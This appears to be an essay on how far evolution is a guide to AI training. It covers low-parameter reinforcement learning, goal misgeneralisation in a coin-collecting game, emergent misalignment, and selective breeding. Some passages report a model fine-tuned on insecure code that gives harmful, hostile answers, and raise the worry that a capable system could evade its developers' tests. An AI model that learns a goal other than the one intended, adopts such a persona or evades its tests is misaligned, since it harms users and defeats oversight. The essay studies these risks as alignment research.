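The contrast with evolution is therefore enormous for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning. *Bits per sample* points out that each attempt in reinforcement learning takes much more computation than a token of pretraining and, for most of training, supplies much less information. Yet developers often use reinforcement learning to decide which of a model's possible behaviors to encourage, adjusting billions of parameters with a signal that may carry no more information than natural selection's.

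### Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, it should need few adjustable parameters. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a compact correction:

W′ = W + BA

For a matrix W of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, B can be a single column of 1,000 numbers and A a single row of 1,000. Their product changes all million weights, but training adjusts only 2,000 numbers. The correction's rank is the number of such column-and-row pairs.

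Thinking Machines Lab trained language models on math problems and found that a rank-1 correction to the weights worked as well as adjusting every weight. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. The rank-1 correction had three million parameters, far more than it needed to store that information.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes each new weight matrix as

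W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns already in W, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, which many layers can share. The researchers applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and tested it on grade-school math problems. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions.

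| Parameters trained | Accuracy with reinforcement learning | Accuracy with supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs more capacity because a written solution contains many irrelevant details that the model cannot distinguish from the relevant ones. A reward supplies less information but identifies what matters. A later paper, *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats it as established that a small number of parameters can hold the updates from reinforcement learning.

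The model probably learned less about reasoning than the 15-point gain suggests. Morris and colleagues list a score of 88 percent for the same untrained model under another group's test procedure, so part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the form the test requires. Across six sets of mostly harder problems, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the improvement from training every weight. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

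TinyLoRA resembles an extremely small genome. The model has almost 600 million parameters for each of the 13 numbers that TinyLoRA trains, far above any compression ratio in the g-network experiments. But those 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, only modify a model that already contains nearly everything it needs. They would accomplish nothing in a network with random weights.

Adjusting every parameter therefore doesn't distinguish this kind of training from evolution, but the order of events might. A genome has to set up human motivation before the brain has learned any concepts, whereas developers can first pretrain a model on human writing and then adjust what it does with the concepts it has learned. This difference supports the original argument's conclusion that evolution is a poor guide, but for a different reason.

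### Many goals can fit the same training

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the evolution analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not deny that gradient descent controls weights more finely than evolution controls brains, but they worry that finer control does not determine which goal a system learns when many goals would lead to the same behavior in training.

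In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end. Gradient descent could adjust every weight during training, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the result depended on which behavior was easier to learn.

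In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist supposes that a good future depends on getting 100 bits of an AI system's goals right. A random choice would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Pretraining supplies far more than 100 bits, but most of them may concern something else. In the coin game, a million levels with the coin at the right-hand end supply no information about which of the two goals the designers intended, while a single level with the coin elsewhere could supply some.

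The optimist in the dialogue replies that developers can supply such examples whenever they like. Evolution rewarded reproduction however it was achieved, the optimist argues, while developers can specify the desired response in billions of situations. Langosco and colleagues' experiment also supports this reply, because moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. The researchers could fix the problem because they knew which two goals to separate and could easily see whether the agent had reached the coin. With a more capable AI system, developers may not think of the alternative goal, or may be unable to judge which response is correct.

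The optimist also argues that evolution's result was less surprising than the analogy suggests. Selection favored people who found food, mated, made allies and avoided disease, and people want food, sex, friends and health. An observer who knew which behaviors had led to reproduction could have predicted many human motives. On this view, training tends to instill a desire for the things it rewards directly, not for the abstract quantity behind them. Developers would then have to choose those rewards carefully, but would not have to expect unpredictable goals.

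Pretraining gives developers another advantage over evolution, because a language model learns about human values from text, while our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, that a model can understand a motive without sharing it, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without becoming drunk. If so, pretraining alone doesn't ensure that a model shares human values, but later training might still connect its behavior to the concepts it has learned.

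### Whether a narrow genome made people friendlier

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also use the genomic bottleneck to argue for pessimism. They say our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a small genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simplest solution was to build people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of separate patterns, so it is under less pressure to find that solution.

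A calculation like the one about red berries shows how this could work. Suppose honesty works better than lying in 980 of 1,000 kinds of situation and worse in the other 20. At about ten bits per exception, a genome with 50 spare bits can hold a general rule of honesty and four or five exceptions, while a network with billions of parameters can hold all 20. The larger network therefore fits the training signal better and is less honest. But it learns to lie only if training rewards lying in those 20 situations. A different signal could lead it to use the same capacity to learn 20 subtle points of good conduct.

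Genome size cannot fully explain human friendship. As the supplement notes, lions also develop from small genomes, yet they kill other lions' cubs. Frank's theory also challenges the assumption that having many parameters leads to complicated solutions.

An experiment with language models shows that a bottleneck can favor a general trait over a narrow skill. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming and measured how many of its responses were harmful or hostile but still coherent.

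| Parameters trained | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All | 0.3% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small, low-rank correction has too few parameters to encode a specialized skill for writing insecure code. Training instead strengthens a broadly malicious "persona" already in the model, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely. With more parameters, training can produce the skill without strengthening the persona. Measurements of the model's internal activity fit this account, since low-rank training moved it toward the persona and full training moved it slightly away.

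This resembles the mechanism Yudkowsky and Soares propose for friendship, but here the general trait was harmful and more parameters made the model safer. If the same mechanism operated in human evolution, a small genome would have favored whichever general trait was simple and useful, whether good or bad.

The effect also depended on the model and the data. Versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters did not show it. When the researchers trained all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on openly harmful medical advice, about 22 percent of its responses were misaligned. The rank-1 model had also barely learned its task, since only 1.4 percent of its answers contained insecure code, compared with 5.4 percent at rank 64. Still, models trained on the same examples generalized very differently depending on how many parameters training could change. The number of trainable parameters may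 therefore affect values even when it has little effect on test scores.

### Dogs, hens and selective breeding

Animal breeding separates the effect of a small genome from the effect of what selection favors. Breeders work through the same kind of genome as natural selection, but they choose which behavior to favor. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this makes breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits within the current range of human behavior, and that careful breeding might fail only at abilities far beyond ours.

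Dogs support this argument. People bred them to live and work with humans, and most are friendly to their owners. Breeders did this without having to understand the brain or put a definition of a good companion in the genome. If a small genome prevented selection from producing an intended motive, breeding for temperament should not work. Its success suggests that people are indifferent to genetic fitness mainly because no one selected them to care about it, and much less because their genome is small. This weakens the bottleneck argument's explanation but supports its conclusion.

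Breeding can also produce unwanted results. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions an experiment in which insects selected for small populations evolved to eat each other's larvae instead of having fewer offspring. Farmers who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive birds that made their neighbors less productive.

The hens also show how a breeder can correct such a mistake. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages of related hens by their combined output. Selection no longer favored aggressive hens, because they harmed birds whose eggs counted toward the same total. Within a few generations of this change in the selection criterion, deaths fell sharply and egg production rose, while the genome stayed the same size.

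Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's position reply that breeders correct only the problems they notice. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to humans, but selection did not remove the color because the deer that tigers hunt have trouble distinguishing orange from green. Similarly, developers may leave an AI system free to vary in ways their tests do not detect. Developers also lack the breeder's advantage of starting with a familiar animal. Dogs descend from wolves, which already lived in groups and cooperated with each other.

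The comparison favors AI developers in other ways. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent calculates a change to every weight. Nobody could breed an animal to speak fluent English, but language models learn it in a single training run. But dogs have never been more capable than their breeders, so their loyalty is weak evidence about a system that could recognize and evade its developers' tests.

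The coin game could help show how much the bottleneck itself affects which goal an agent learns. Researchers could train some agents directly and others through g-networks of several sizes, while varying the share of training levels in which the coin moves. They could then test how often each agent goes for the coin when it is in a new position. If agents with smaller genomes chose the coin more or less often after training on the same levels, the bottleneck would have influenced the goal they learned. If only the training levels mattered, the size of the human genome would be a poor reason to treat human values as a special case.
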